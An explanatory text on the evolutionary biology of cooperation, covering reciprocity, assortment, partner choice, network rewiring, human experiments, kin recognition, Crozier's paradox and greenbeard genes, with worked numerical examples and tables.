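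Mistakes can speed up the invasion of tit-for-tat players by unconditional cooperators. If one tit-for-tat player accidentally refuses to help, the other retaliates, and the two may go on punishing each other for many rounds. Unconditional cooperators avoid this, so they can spread by selection as well as by drift. Discriminators that rely on a fixed mark are less vulnerable. If they fail to recognise one cooperator in ten, they save the cost of helping it without provoking retaliation, and unconditional cooperators with the same mark earn a payoff 0.1 lower per meeting. If they recognise every cooperator, the two types do equally well as long as defectors are absent.

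Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied these changes in finite populations with mutation. The populations moved from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. Under some conditions they spent almost all their time at tit-for-tat, even though, of the three strategies, only defection did strictly better against itself than either rival did against it.

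Whether defectors can return also depends on how often they try. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *The dynamics of indirect reciprocity*, found that in some situations defectors can invade only if their attempts are rare enough. Each failed attempt hurts unconditional cooperators more than discriminators, because unconditional cooperators help every defector they meet. Frequent attempts therefore keep discriminators common, while a long period without attempts allows their share to drift down.

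Mutation can also help cooperation by keeping a population varied. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, studied strategies that remember only one round. These normally reach high levels of cooperation only if the benefit is more than twice the cost. At intermediate mutation rates, a benefit barely above the cost was enough, partly because the variety made defection less stable. Variety may have this effect because mutation keeps adding reciprocators to a population of defectors, and in our example the threshold for tit-for-tat is only one eighteenth of the population.

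### Repetition combined with assortment

Imhof and colleagues allowed three strategies, and reciprocity looks less dependable when many more are possible. In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012), van Veelen, García and colleagues let mutation produce any strategy that a finite automaton can carry out, meaning any rule with a limited number of internal states. Repetition alone did not lead to high levels of cooperation. Populations kept switching between cooperation and defection, and defection was substantially more frequent.

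The cause was what van Veelen and colleagues call indirect invasion. A mutant that does as well as the residents spreads by chance and lets in a third strategy that the residents would have kept out. The drift from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation is an example. According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, no strategy in the repeated game is safe from indirect invasion.

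Once a small amount of assortment was added, selection favoured high levels of cooperation, with strategies that made help conditional on the partner's behaviour. This is partly because populations can leave defection more easily than cooperation. In our example, when r is just above 1/21, tit-for-tat can invade defectors directly, but defectors can invade only after enough cooperators have stopped discriminating.

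García summed up the recipe for human cooperation as "a bit of structure and a lot of repetition" in the Max Planck Society's *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012). But when assortment is already strong, more repetition can reduce cooperation, because reciprocity can also protect uncooperative behaviour from invasion.

In a constructed example, r = 0.4 and unconditional cooperators would take over if partners met only once. But partners play a long repeated game, and residents help each other only in every second round and stop helping anyone who departs from this pattern, even by helping more. Residents earn an average of 1 per round. An unconditional cooperator earns 2 per round with its own kind but loses 1 with residents, for an average of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. This is less than residents earn, so unconditional cooperators can't spread, and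 the population stays at half the cooperation it could have.

Relatedness and reciprocity can also succeed together where each would fail alone. Lehmann and Keller combine them in one condition. Let k be the probability that partners meet again multiplied by the probability that they remember what happened. If the helper gets no direct return, partners respond fully to the help they remember and everyone interacts with relatives, selection favours more helping when

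kb − c + r(b − kc) > 0.

With k = 0.3 and no relatedness, the left side is −0.1. A relatedness of 0.1 alone would also be far too low, since rb would be 0.3. With both, the left side is 0.17, so helping increases. The formula applies where individuals already respond to one another, so it better explains how cooperation grows than how the first reciprocators survive.

#### Reciprocity and competing groups

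Reciprocity has another weakness when cooperation is a matter of degree, as it often is. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) simulated pairs who took turns sending each other any part of an endowment, and the recipient got double the amount sent. A strategy consisted of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's last transfer.

Strategies that gave more than they received often spread at first. Once everyone opened with high transfers, they could give little more, so the exact response rule hardly affected payoffs and drifted. This allowed strategies that gave more in response to low transfers but less in response to high ones to invade. Strategies that always gave less than they received then replaced these, and cooperation collapsed. Increasing the number of interactions from 100 to 1,000 had little or no effect.

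Competition between groups did not reliably produce cooperation by itself either. It worked only when few individuals migrated, the richer group was very likely to win, and groups still had their gains from cooperation when they competed. In the simulations, combining group competition with repeated interactions inside groups often produced much more cooperation than the sum of their separate effects.

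Differences between groups accounted for only about 4 to 7 per cent of the total variation in strategies, but competition between groups gave the more cooperative ones just enough advantage to offset the drift. If we read that figure as a rough index of assortment, it is far below the one half that unconditional helpers would need when each transfer is doubled.

Efferson and colleagues then had members of two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, play a single round of a similar game. First movers sent more to members of their own group than to outsiders. Second movers tended to give members of their own group more than they had received from them, and outsiders less. Of the three models, only the combined one regularly predicted this pattern. The experiment is good evidence of how people treat insiders and outsiders today, but weaker evidence of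 how that behaviour evolved, since people could have learned it from the norms they grew up with.

### Reputation

Direct reciprocity is of little use to people who rarely meet the same partner twice. In indirect reciprocity, they rely instead on how a partner has treated others. Lehmann and Keller regard the two as the same kind of selection with different sources of information.

Suppose an individual knows a partner's reputation with probability q, helps everyone it does not know to be a defector, and never misjudges a cooperator. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives the payoffs for this case, where h = 1 and f = 1 − q. Discriminators who are already common can then keep defectors out if q > c/b. This condition has the form of Hamilton's rule, with the chance of knowing a partner's reputation in place of relatedness. If partners meet at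 random and q = 0.9, discriminators must make up about 5.6 per cent of the population before they can spread, the same share that tit-for-tat needs when w = 0.9.

If observers think badly of anyone who refuses to help, a discriminator that refuses a defector damages its own reputation. Brush, Brännström and Dieckmann (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with negative assortment and limited information can promote cooperation*, modelled discriminators who judge others this way. These discriminators observe part of the population each round, sometimes forget what they saw, and help strangers half the time. In the main examples, the benefit is ten times the cost and the game lasts ten rounds.

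A population of defectors was always stable in this model, so a few discriminators could never invade it. With enough discriminators and no assortment, the population cycled. Discriminators replaced defectors, unconditional cooperators replaced discriminators, and defectors then exploited the unconditional cooperators. A large enough disturbance could let defectors take over permanently.

Cooperation became stable when individuals were slightly less likely to meet their own type, which is called negative assortment. Discriminators then met more unconditional cooperators, who always helped them, and fewer other discriminators, who sometimes refused. This raised the share of discriminators until there were enough to keep defectors out. Negative assortment usually harms cooperation because it separates cooperators from each other, but here it mainly mixes two types that both help, and defectors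 are too rare to profit much from it. Brush and colleagues found that discriminators could also stabilise cooperation by paying more attention to one another's behaviour than to the other types' behaviour.

Better information sometimes let defectors invade. In one example, discriminators observed 30 per cent of the population in each round. When they remembered each known individual from one round to the next with probability 0.6, they and the unconditional cooperators kept defectors out. With perfect memory, defectors invaded and coexisted with both. Better-informed discriminators gave more help to unconditional cooperators, who therefore became more common and easier to exploit. If discriminators observed much more of the population, they could keep defectors out again, because they then recognised enough defectors to make up for being fewer themselves.

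Even a tiny loss of payoff from obtaining information could let defectors take over. In another example, defectors stayed out when discriminators lost 0.005 over the whole game, coexisted with the others at 0.035, and took over at 0.065. By comparison, two individuals who helped each other in all ten rounds would earn 90 each. The loss has such a large effect because discriminators and unconditional cooperators earn the same when they coexist, so a small extra loss to one reduces its share of the population.

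Some of these difficulties arise because reputations are assigned crudely, as either good or bad. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* examines the "leading eight", a set of social norms that let people refuse a partner with a bad reputation without losing their own good one. Cooperation becomes almost universal when everyone follows these norms, but observers have to agree about who deserves help. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* proposes a finer scale, so that a single misjudged act need not turn a good reputation into a bad one.

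### Passing help on to strangers

In generalised reciprocity, an individual helps its next partner if its last one helped it. This takes very little memory and no recognition of individuals. In *Assortment and the evolution of generalized reciprocity*, Rankin and Taborsky (2009) asked whether it could evolve in a large population where nobody meets the same partner twice.

Generalised reciprocators could not invade defectors if partners met at random. With assortment, they could do so in the donation game only if rb > c, the same condition as for unconditional cooperators. A generalised reciprocator helps if its last partner helped it, but that help carries no information about the next partner. At any moment, it is therefore as likely to help a defector as one of its own kind. In the hit-and-false-alarm model, this means h equals f, so it has no advantage over an unconditional cooperator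 in getting started. Once r is high enough for generalised reciprocators to resist defectors, unconditional cooperators can invade them.

Rankin and Taborsky found that generalised reciprocity can resist both defectors and unconditional cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma with negative synergy, such as the temptation game. If generalised reciprocators help in the first round with probability one half, this holds when r lies between 0.375 and 0.5. But in a population of their own kind they still help only half the time, because each passes on the help or refusal it last received.

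## Choosing and leaving partners

A generalised reciprocator that gets no help refuses to help its next partner, who was not involved. It could instead leave the partner that failed to help, or avoid meeting such partners. When cooperators use what they know about others to decide whom to meet, discrimination produces assortment, because cooperators spend more time with each other and the defectors they turn away are left with other defectors.

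### Picking from several candidates

Active choice of one's own type from k random candidates is also called selective assortment. It requires an individual to see how the candidates behave, or some reliable sign of it, before dealing with any of them. Izquierdo and colleagues work out its effect on a whole population. In the donation game, cooperators earn b − c − b(1 − x)^k on average, because they lose the benefit only when all k candidates defect. Defectors earn bx^k, because they get a cooperator only when all k candidates cooperate. With b = 3 and c = 1, these formulas give the following results.

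| Candidates seen | Share above which cooperators increase | Share at which they settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0% |
| 2 | 21% | 79% |
| 10 | 4% | 96% |
| 41 | 1% | 99% |

Having more candidates lowers the starting threshold but never removes it, since a lone cooperator has no other cooperator to choose. A population of defectors is therefore always stable, but a population of cooperators never is, because the first defector can choose only cooperators.

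The model assumes that defectors also prefer their own type, although each would earn more from a cooperator. If defectors picked cooperators, and cooperators could not refuse, both types would find a cooperator equally often and r would be zero. If cooperators can refuse, defectors end up together because nobody else accepts them, as in Bergstrom's model of labels. Izquierdo and colleagues also count only the meetings that an individual starts, so a cooperator loses nothing when a defector picks it. This makes cooperation look somewhat easier than it would be if both sides of every meeting counted.

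The formulas leave out the time spent searching for a partner. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* instead measures what individuals lose by being choosy in terms of time, and this loss depends on how quickly they meet new candidates and how long partnerships last. Suppose one candidate in a hundred cooperates, and a cooperator that refuses all the others needs one round to examine each candidate. It searches for 100 rounds on average. If the partnership then lasts ten rounds, the cooperator earns 20 in 110 rounds, or 0.18 per round. If it lasts a thousand rounds, the average is 1.8 per round. Being choosy is therefore most beneficial when individuals find partners quickly and stay with them for a long time.

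### Leaving after a defection

An individual that cannot judge potential partners in advance can still leave one that defects. It needs to observe just its partner's last move, but it identifies each defector only after helping that defector once.

Leaving partners sorts the population because cooperators who find each other stop looking. In the earlier example of walking away, half the population cooperated, but cooperators made up only 24 per cent of those looking for a partner. A defector returns to this pool after every round and mostly meets other defectors there.

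When b = 3, c = 1 and partnerships between cooperators last ten rounds on average, cooperators increase if they make up more than about 9 per cent of the population, and they settle at about 91 per cent. If these partnerships last 50 rounds, the threshold falls to 1.6 per cent and the final share rises to 98.4 per cent. Some defectors always remain, because when defectors are rare enough, each one finds a new cooperator to exploit in almost every round.

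*Leave and let leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2014) simulated 400 individuals who could leave their partners but not retaliate. Each individual either always cooperated or always defected. Its strategy also fixed whether it stayed with a partner who cooperated and with one who defected, which makes eight possible strategies. In every round, single individuals paired up at random, everyone played, and individuals left if their strategy required it. Some individuals then died, and newcomers copied strategies in proportion to their payoffs, except for 5 per cent who received a random strategy.

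When individuals lived for five rounds on average, cooperation almost vanished. When they lived for 50, substantial cooperation developed whichever of the eight strategies the population started with. When they lived for 20, populations typically settled into either very little cooperation or a substantial amount, and sometimes switched between the two. In the long-lived populations, the two most common strategies both left partners who defected, but one cooperated and the other defected.

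Cooperation could therefore start among defectors in this model, but mutation kept supplying other cooperators. Half of the random strategies were cooperative, so mutation alone made one newcomer in forty a cooperator.

#### Leaving or retaliating

Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, compared populations whose members could only retaliate against a partner with populations whose members could also leave. As in van Veelen and García's work on repeated games, mutation could produce any finite automaton. New partners knew nothing about each other's past. The option to leave raised average cooperation by 42 per cent across benefit-to-cost ratios from 1 to 6 and a wide range of partnership lengths, and did not lower it for any combination of the two. Graser and colleagues note that the exact percentage depends on the range of ratios tested.

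The result is surprising because leaving also helps cheats to escape retaliation. A population in which everyone cooperates from the first round is unstable, because a mutant that defects and moves on earns 3 in every round while the residents earn 2. But a population can protect itself by starting every partnership with mutual defection and then cooperating. Suppose a partnership has a 0.9 chance of surviving each round if neither partner leaves. The residents then spend one round in ten on mutual defection and average 1.8 per round. A mutant that also defects in the second round, and then has to find a new partner, averages about 1.4. With our payoffs, one opening round of defection is enough to protect cooperation if undisturbed partnerships last more than two rounds on average.

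A resident that stays with a defector and retaliates keeps it from exploiting anyone else, so retaliation works better than leaving against the very first defectors. When there are more defectors, they fill the pool of singles, and leaving hurts them more than retaliation does. An individual who has just met a defector does better by staying and defecting only if nearly every replacement would defect too. In the model, this happens only in populations where defectors are already winning.

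The option to leave also gives a population of defectors a new route to cooperation. A mutant that defects and leaves after every round does as well as the other defectors, so it can take over only by chance. If it does, a second mutant can invade by defecting in the first round, staying, and then cooperating only if its partner has stayed too. It never helps those that leave, because they are gone by the second round. This route works however long partnerships are expected to last.

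#### When leaving is too easy or too hard

In *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, Khodarinova and Webb let players end an association and live alone. They found that this option makes cooperation more likely if the payoff from living alone is neither too high nor too low. If it is higher than the payoff from mutual cooperation, nobody gains from having a partner. If it is lower than the payoff from mutual defection, a cooperator that meets a defector does better to stay and defect too.

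When partners are easy to replace, another reason to help them can also weaken. Someone who depends on a partner has a stake in keeping that partner alive and well, even when nobody is watching. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* shows that this stake shrinks when individuals can switch to another capable partner. More choice can therefore reduce unobserved help even while it increases the help that others see.

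### How choosiness and cooperation rise together

In the models so far, individuals either cooperate or defect. McNamara, Barta and colleagues (2008), in *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, let both cooperation and choosiness vary by degrees. Each individual inherits two fixed traits: the effort it makes for its partner, and the least effort it accepts in return. If the partner makes less effort than that, the individual leaves and loses some fitness in finding another.

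According to the University of Bristol's *Why it pays to be choosy*, leaving a partner is worthwhile only if better partners exist and there is time left to benefit from one. Suppose your partner's effort is worth 1 to you per round, half of the possible replacements would give you 2 and the rest would give you 1, and you lose 3 by switching. Leaving gains you 0.5 per round on average, so it is worthwhile if more than six rounds remain. If only one replacement in ten is better, it is worthwhile only if more than 30 rounds remain.

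If everyone made the same effort, no new partner would be better than the current one, so choosiness would bring no advantage. McNamara and colleagues found that the level of cooperation depends critically on how much variation is maintained by processes such as mutation. With enough variation, selection favours some choosiness. Uncooperative individuals then lose their partners, and finding new ones lowers their payoff. Yam notes in *Choosiness for Cooperation* that these losses add up for players whose partners keep leaving them. Selection therefore favours more effort, which makes it worthwhile to demand more of partners, so effort and choosiness increase together.

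This process can begin in an uncooperative population because mutation keeps producing individuals who are slightly more generous than the rest, so choosy individuals have better partners to choose. Choice between all-or-nothing types, by contrast, needs some cooperators to be there already. If mutants were rare or lives were short, a choosy individual would mostly waste effort searching for better partners.

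Choosy individuals do not always take over a population. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* reports simulations in which about half of the population preferred partners with good reputations and the rest accepted random partners. Cooperation averaged 88 per cent. When most individuals cooperate, a random partner is usually a good one, so choosers have little advantage.

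### Rewiring a network

In a network, individuals have several partners at once and can replace one without giving up the others. Kun, Boza and Scheuring (2010), in *Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations*, placed a single cooperator among 99 defectors and estimated how often cooperation took over. They ran each combination of settings a million times. As in the network rule b/c > k, individuals died at random and their neighbours competed for the empty places.

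From time to time, an individual reviewed its links. Cooperators were more likely to drop a link to a defector than any other link, but they could recognise a defector only after interacting with it. Kun and colleagues tried three ways of finding a replacement:

- Under random choice, the individual links to someone at random, who gives up one of its own links at random.
- Under "get rid of defectors", the new partner gives up a link to a defector if it has one.
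- Under "the friend of my friend is my friend", the individual looks among the partners of a cooperating partner, and the one it picks also gives up a defector if it can.

Rewiring without regard to type made it harder for cooperators to take over, because it broke up clusters. Selective rewiring made it easier under all three rules, and in some settings it let cooperation spread where it could not have on a fixed network. The second and third rules worked better than random choice.

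Kun and colleagues then let defectors drop other defectors too. More selective rewiring now reduced the cooperator's chances under random choice, but still increased them under the other two rules. This is probably because a cooperator gives up an existing partner when a defector links to it. Under random choice, it may lose another cooperator, whereas under the other rules it drops a defector if it has one, and is then no worse off than before.

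Searching for partners carries no penalty in this model, but it doesn't remove defectors from the network. Everyone keeps the same number of links, so a defector that loses one partner immediately gets another. The first cooperator can only swap one defector for another until it has offspring nearby that it can keep as partners. Limited dispersal therefore starts the cluster of cooperators, and partner choice helps maintain it.

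The cooperator's chances were best when individuals had about 14 to 18 partners on average. A defector badly harms a small cluster, while clusters have trouble forming when individuals have very many partners. Kun and colleagues find it suggestive that many social animals have similar numbers of associates. Some of the animals they list fit, including guppies and ring-tailed coatis, but killer whales have about two associates and bottlenose dolphins about five. The comparison supports the model only weakly, especially since many other things affect how many associates an animal has.

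### Does assortment itself evolve?

Individuals who choose partners one by one change a population's assortment without aiming to, but a community can also change its matching rule deliberately. Nax and Rigos (2015), in *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas*, model this as a continual vote on the index r. The more individuals earned, the more likely they are to vote for a higher r if they were paired with their own type, or for a lower r if they were in a mixed pair. The index moves in the direction with more votes, while the share of cooperators follows the replicator equation.

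In the long run, assortment (r) is stable only at 0 and 1. The donation game shows why a population with few cooperators is unlikely to reach r = 1. In a mixed pair, the cooperator votes for more assortment and the defector for less, so their votes cancel. Pairs of cooperators tend to vote for more and pairs of defectors for less, with equal strength, so assortment increases only when more than half of the population cooperates. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation increases only when r is above one third.

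When cooperators are few, the population thus votes away the assortment they need. If r and the share of cooperators adjust at the same basic speed, cooperators who start at 10 per cent of the population win only if r starts above about 0.87, and those who start at 1 per cent need it to start above 0.99. If r adjusts ten times more slowly, cooperators who start at 1 per cent can win when r starts at about 0.68, because they have more time to become a majority.

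However, random matching usually wins in a snowdrift game where two cooperators each earn less than half of what a defector gets from a cooperator. Even cooperators paired with each other tend to vote against assortment. Only cooperators paired with defectors want more of it, and their number falls as assortment increases.

Nax and Rigos attribute the all-or-nothing result to the lack of any cost for maintaining assortment, and they suggest that such costs could explain the intermediate levels found in reality. They also assume a matching rule that the whole population shares and can vote on, which fits a club or a village better than most animal populations.

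### Experiments with people

David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis (2011) tested rewiring in *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans*. They recruited 785 people online and placed them in networks of about 20. In each round, a player either paid 50 units per neighbour to give each neighbour 100, or did nothing. Some networks stayed fixed and others changed at random after every round. In the other two conditions, the researchers selected 10 or 30 per cent of all pairs after each round. One member of each selected pair learned what the other had just done and decided whether the two should be linked.

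Cooperation declined in the fixed and random networks and when players could revise only 10 per cent of the pairs, but it stayed high when they could revise 30 per cent. Players tended to break links with defectors and form links with cooperators. This sorted players by behaviour, but it also gave everyone a reason to cooperate, since defectors lost partners. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much sorting would achieve if people's behaviour were fixed, as it is in most of the models.

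In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, Jing Wang, Siddharth Suri and Duncan Watts (2012) let groups of 24 participants propose and delete links. Cooperation, average payoffs and assortment all increased. Even fairly slow updating had a large effect, whereas the 10 per cent condition in the earlier experiment failed, so how fast updating must be seems to depend on the details of the game. With standard payoffs, cooperators mostly avoided forming new links with defectors but seldom cut the links they already had with them. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperators did cut such links, cooperation was higher and lasted longer.

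*Core-Periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks* (2011) reports that in the first several rounds, cooperators very rarely proposed another round to a partner who had defected. Later they were more forgiving towards defectors they had just met. The study suggests that by then they could tolerate the risk and hoped to persuade some of these partners to cooperate.

Experimenters can also do the sorting themselves. In *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation among Like-Minded People* (2005), Simon Gächter and Christian Thöni first had people contribute once to a shared pot. They then ranked the participants by contribution, put similar contributors into groups of three, and told them how the groups were formed. Over ten rounds, groups of high contributors cooperated more than even the most cooperative randomly formed groups. Groups of low contributors also gave a good deal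 at first, although their cooperation eventually collapsed. Many of them were evidently willing to contribute while they could still benefit from later rounds, so a single low contribution did not mean that someone was a committed defector.

Many people in these experiments were willing to cooperate from the start, so the results are better evidence that sorting can sustain cooperation than that it can help a few cooperators among defectors.

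In *The rise of cooperation in correlated matching prisoners dilemma* (2007), Chun-Lei Yang, Jack Yue and I-Tang Yu studied more directly how cooperation starts, by pairing players who had made similar choices in earlier rounds. When the matching used a weighted history of those choices, some groups cooperated much more than randomly matched groups, but others defected even more than those groups did. Matching by history rewards cooperation only when there are other cooperators to meet, so groups that begin with slightly different numbers of cooperators can end up with very different levels of cooperation.

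## Recognising relatives and recognising shared genes

Individuals that choose partners by their conduct must see how others behave or remember how they behaved. An individual can also decide whom to help by a scent, a song or a molecule on a cell's surface. Such a cue may indicate that another individual is a relative or carries the gene for helping.

In kin recognition, an individual judges from location, familiarity or similarity whether another is a relative. A bird may help those it grew up with in the nest, or those that sing a song it learned from its family. An animal may also favour others that smell like itself, which Richard Dawkins called the armpit effect. Relatives are alike across the whole genome (full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2 at every gene), so an individual that recognises and helps them also helps copies of any gene for helping, wherever it sits.

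A greenbeard is a gene, or a tightly linked set of genes, that causes its carriers to favour other carriers, whatever their ancestry. Two strangers who share one have a relatedness of 1 at that gene and about zero at most others. Gardner and West (2009) complain in *Greenbeards* that biologists often confuse greenbeards with kin recognition. The difference matters because kin recognition based on inherited labels tends to destroy the variety of labels it needs, while greenbeards are vulnerable to cheats.

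### Crozier's paradox

In 1986 Ross Crozier pointed out a difficulty with using inherited labels to recognise relatives. If individuals help anyone who shares their label, those with a common label meet more matching partners and receive more help. They leave more offspring, which makes their label more common still. Rare labels disappear, and once everybody has the same label, it no longer distinguishes relatives from strangers.

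*Host–parasite coevolution and the stability of genetic kin recognition* (Scott, Grafen and West, 2023) gives a model that can quantify this. Suppose a quarter of an individual's encounters are with genetically identical relatives and the rest are with unrelated strangers. A relative always has the individual's label, and a stranger has it with a probability equal to the label's frequency in the population.

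| Share of the population with the label | Chance that the first partner matches | Chance that a matching partner is a relative |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 97% |
| 10% | 33% | 77% |
| 50% | 63% | 40% |
| 100% | 100% | 25% |

If everyone helps partners who share their label, with b = 3 and c = 1, individuals with the 1 per cent label gain about 0.5 per encounter and those with the 50 per cent label gain 1.25, so the common label spreads. When it is the only one left, individuals help everyone they meet, but only a quarter of the recipients are relatives. Then rb is 0.75, less than c, and defectors take over.

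The last column of the table points to a possible solution, which Alan Grafen proposed in 1990. Individuals with common labels receive more help, but sharing a common label is poor evidence of kinship. If helpers are equally frequent among carriers of every label, helping a match is worthwhile in our example only when fewer than two thirds of the population have the label. Defectors therefore spread among individuals with very common labels, while those with rare labels keep helping, because nearly every match is a relative. Individuals with rare labels have fewer matches, but each match is more likely to help.

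François Rousset and Denis Roze later found that this advantage is large enough to keep labels diverse only under restrictive conditions. Sexual reproduction keeps separating the rare labels from the genes for helping, and the extra matches a common label gets normally outweigh whatever association remains.

#### Looking for another match

Those models gave each individual one chance to find a match. In *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier's paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition* (Scott, Grafen and West, 2022), individuals can leave a partner with the wrong label and look for another. One parameter sets the probability that they keep searching after each mismatch. In our example, this probability affects the chance of finding a match as follows.

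| Chance of searching again after a mismatch | Match found with a 1% label | Match found with a 50% label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 78% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 99% |

Without further searching, carriers of the common label find 2.4 times as many matches. With a 0.99 chance of searching again, they find only about 2 per cent more. This nearly removes the advantage that Crozier identified, so even a weak version of Grafen's advantage can keep rare labels in the population. As a rare label spreads, it becomes less reliable evidence of kinship, so its advantage fades and it doesn't replace the others.

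In the 2022 model, groups have 30 members, there are up to a hundred possible labels, and helping gives the recipient three times as much fitness as the helper loses. When searching was unlimited and did not reduce fitness, labels stayed diverse under all the conditions in which selection favoured helping only matching partners. Labels could also stay diverse when searching did reduce fitness. In one case, an individual with a very rare label lost nine times as much fitness from searching as from helping, and recognition still survived in more than half of those conditions.

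The result depends more on whether individuals can keep searching than on how much searching harms them. Birds and mammals that breed cooperatively can often move around a group and choose whom to help. Bacteria mostly have to interact with whichever cells are beside them, so this solution suits them less well, although strong selection can sometimes keep labels diverse even without repeated encounters. The mathematics also leaves out chance differences between groups, which matter when groups are small, but Scott and colleagues' conclusions still tended to hold when they simulated individuals.

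#### Labels that do something else

Crozier himself suggested that selection for some other reason might keep labels diverse. The reason usually proposed is resistance to parasites. Parasites evolve to infect the most common hosts, so rare resistance genes give an advantage, which keeps these genes varied. Animals could then use the same genes to recognise relatives. In mammals, researchers suspected that this role was played by the genes of the major histocompatibility complex (MHC), which help the immune system identify infections.

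The 2023 model tested this idea with parasites that adapt after a delay. The idea held only when the parasites adapted quickly and did moderate or severe damage. If they adapted slowly, they attacked hosts with labels that had been common generations earlier, so the label that was now common could take over. If they did little damage, the advantage of being rare was too small. Very severe damage also caused problems, because labels swung sharply between rare and common unless the parasites adapted almost at once.

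Using resistance genes as labels can also make a population more vulnerable to disease. Helping favours common labels, so it reduces the variety that protects the population from parasites.

Scott and colleagues then added a second set of labels with no effect on resistance and let selection determine which set individuals used. Populations evolved to use whichever set was more varied. If individuals could search for partners often but not without limit, parasites could start a process that ended with the neutral labels:

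1. Parasites keep the resistance labels varied, so individuals that use them mostly help relatives, and the gene for helping spreads.
2. Rare neutral labels are associated with this gene, because helping matches with a rare label is favoured even among individuals that use the neutral set.
3. As the gene for helping spreads, the rare neutral labels become more common with it, and the neutral set becomes varied enough to use.

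Geneticists call the last step hitchhiking. Individuals can then recognise kin by the neutral labels without weakening their resistance to parasites.

Evidence from mice is consistent with relatives being recognised by a label that is separate from parasite resistance. Animals that match at the MHC usually match at many other genes too, so a preference for MHC matches does not prove that the MHC is the label. Green and colleagues separated candidate labels from overall relatedness in house mice and found that the mice recognised relatives by a protein in urine, not by the MHC. A result from one species can't settle the question, but this one weakens the main evidence for the parasite explanation.

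Mate choice is another possible source of variety in labels. *Crozier’s paradox revisited* considers disassortative mating, in which individuals prefer mates with different labels. An individual with a rare label then has more acceptable mates, which can make up for receiving less help.

Many animals avoid the paradox by using learned cues. A bird that treats its nestmates as kin needs no inherited label, but if its mother has several mates, it will often help half-siblings as if they were full siblings. Inherited labels should be more useful where being raised together is a poor guide to ancestry, or where the young never meet their parents. *Kin discrimination in plants* reports that 54 of 66 plant species studied respond differently to kin and non-kin, or to themselves and others. The figure therefore includes responses other than helping relatives, such as a root avoiding competition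 with other roots of the same plant.

### Hamilton's three requirements

Hamilton described the idea behind greenbeards in 1964 as a thought experiment. He imagined a gene with three effects:

- It gives its carriers a noticeable trait.
- It causes them to distinguish individuals with the trait from those without it.
- It causes them to help those with the trait at a cost to themselves.

Such a gene could spread even if its carriers had nothing else in common. Hamilton wanted to show that selection for helping depends on sharing the relevant gene, and that kinship is just the usual reason for sharing it. Dawkins later named this the green-beard effect, after an imaginary gene that makes people grow green beards and help others who have them.

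Carriers of a gene for cooperation can end up together without a visible mark. Hamilton noted in 1975 that the gene might also make them prefer a certain habitat, so that they settle together. As with limited dispersal, this assortment depends on where individuals go, but here the helping gene, or one closely linked to it, influences where they settle.

### Four kinds of greenbeard

Gardner and West classify greenbeards by whether carriers help or harm, and by whether they choose their targets. Some carriers help only one another, while others provide help that any neighbour could receive but only carriers can use. For example, the bacterium *Agrobacterium tumefaciens* inserts a piece of DNA called the Ti plasmid into plant cells, which then make nutrients that only bacteria with the plasmid can eat. Dawkins wrote that greenbeards would not exist in nature, but he described this bacterium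 a few pages later.

A gene can also spread when its carriers harm non-carriers. Some carriers attack only individuals without the gene, while others release a poison to which carriers are immune. Bacteria do this with toxins called bacteriocins. The genes for the toxin and for immunity are close together, so a producer's close relatives survive.

Suppose partners meet at random and a share x of them carry the gene. Helping has the usual b and c, while a harmful act takes d from its victim and a from the actor. The last column below gives the condition for a very rare gene to spread in a population divided into many large groups. M is the average number of migrants arriving in each group per generation, and is small compared with the group size.

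| What carriers do | Carriers increase under random meeting if | Share needed if b = d = 3 and c = a = 1 | Condition for a rare gene in divided populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help only carriers | b > c | any | b/c > 1 |
| Help regardless, but only carriers benefit | x > c/b | 33% | b/c > 2 + 2M |
| Harm only non-carriers | x > a/(a + d) | 25% | d/a > 1 + 2M |
| Harm regardless, but carriers are immune | x > a/d | 33% | d/a > 2 + 2M |

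The first kind discriminates without error, so it can spread from any frequency. A carrier of the second kind loses c in every meeting but gains b only when it meets another carrier, so it spreads only if xb > c.

Harming non-carriers does little to help a rare gene spread. Suppose that in each attack the attacker loses 1 and the victim loses 3. If one individual in a hundred attacks non-carriers, it attacks in about 99 of every 100 meetings and loses 0.99 per meeting on average. A non-carrier is attacked in about one meeting in a hundred and loses 0.03 on average, so attackers decline. When attackers make up half the population, they lose 0.5 on average and non-carriers lose 1.5, so attackers increase.

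Division into groups can help greenbeards spread because a gene that is rare overall may be common where it first appears. If one migrant reaches each group every four generations (M = 0.25), directed harm can start when d is more than 1.5 times a, and the two undirected kinds can start when the effect is more than 2.5 times the cost. With two migrants per generation, these thresholds rise to 5 and 6. Taylor found that with this kind of life cycle, local competition cancels the gain from helping neighbours indiscriminately. Greenbeards can still spread because they affect carriers and non-carriers differently.

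#### Spite and negative relatedness

Spite is behaviour that harms both the actor and the recipient. It can satisfy Hamilton's rule because relatedness is measured against the population average, so an actor has negative relatedness to a recipient who is less similar to it than average. Carriers of a greenbeard gene have a relatedness of 1 to each other at that gene. Their average relatedness to the whole population must be zero, so if a fraction x of the population carries the gene, their relatedness to non-carriers is −x/(1 − x).

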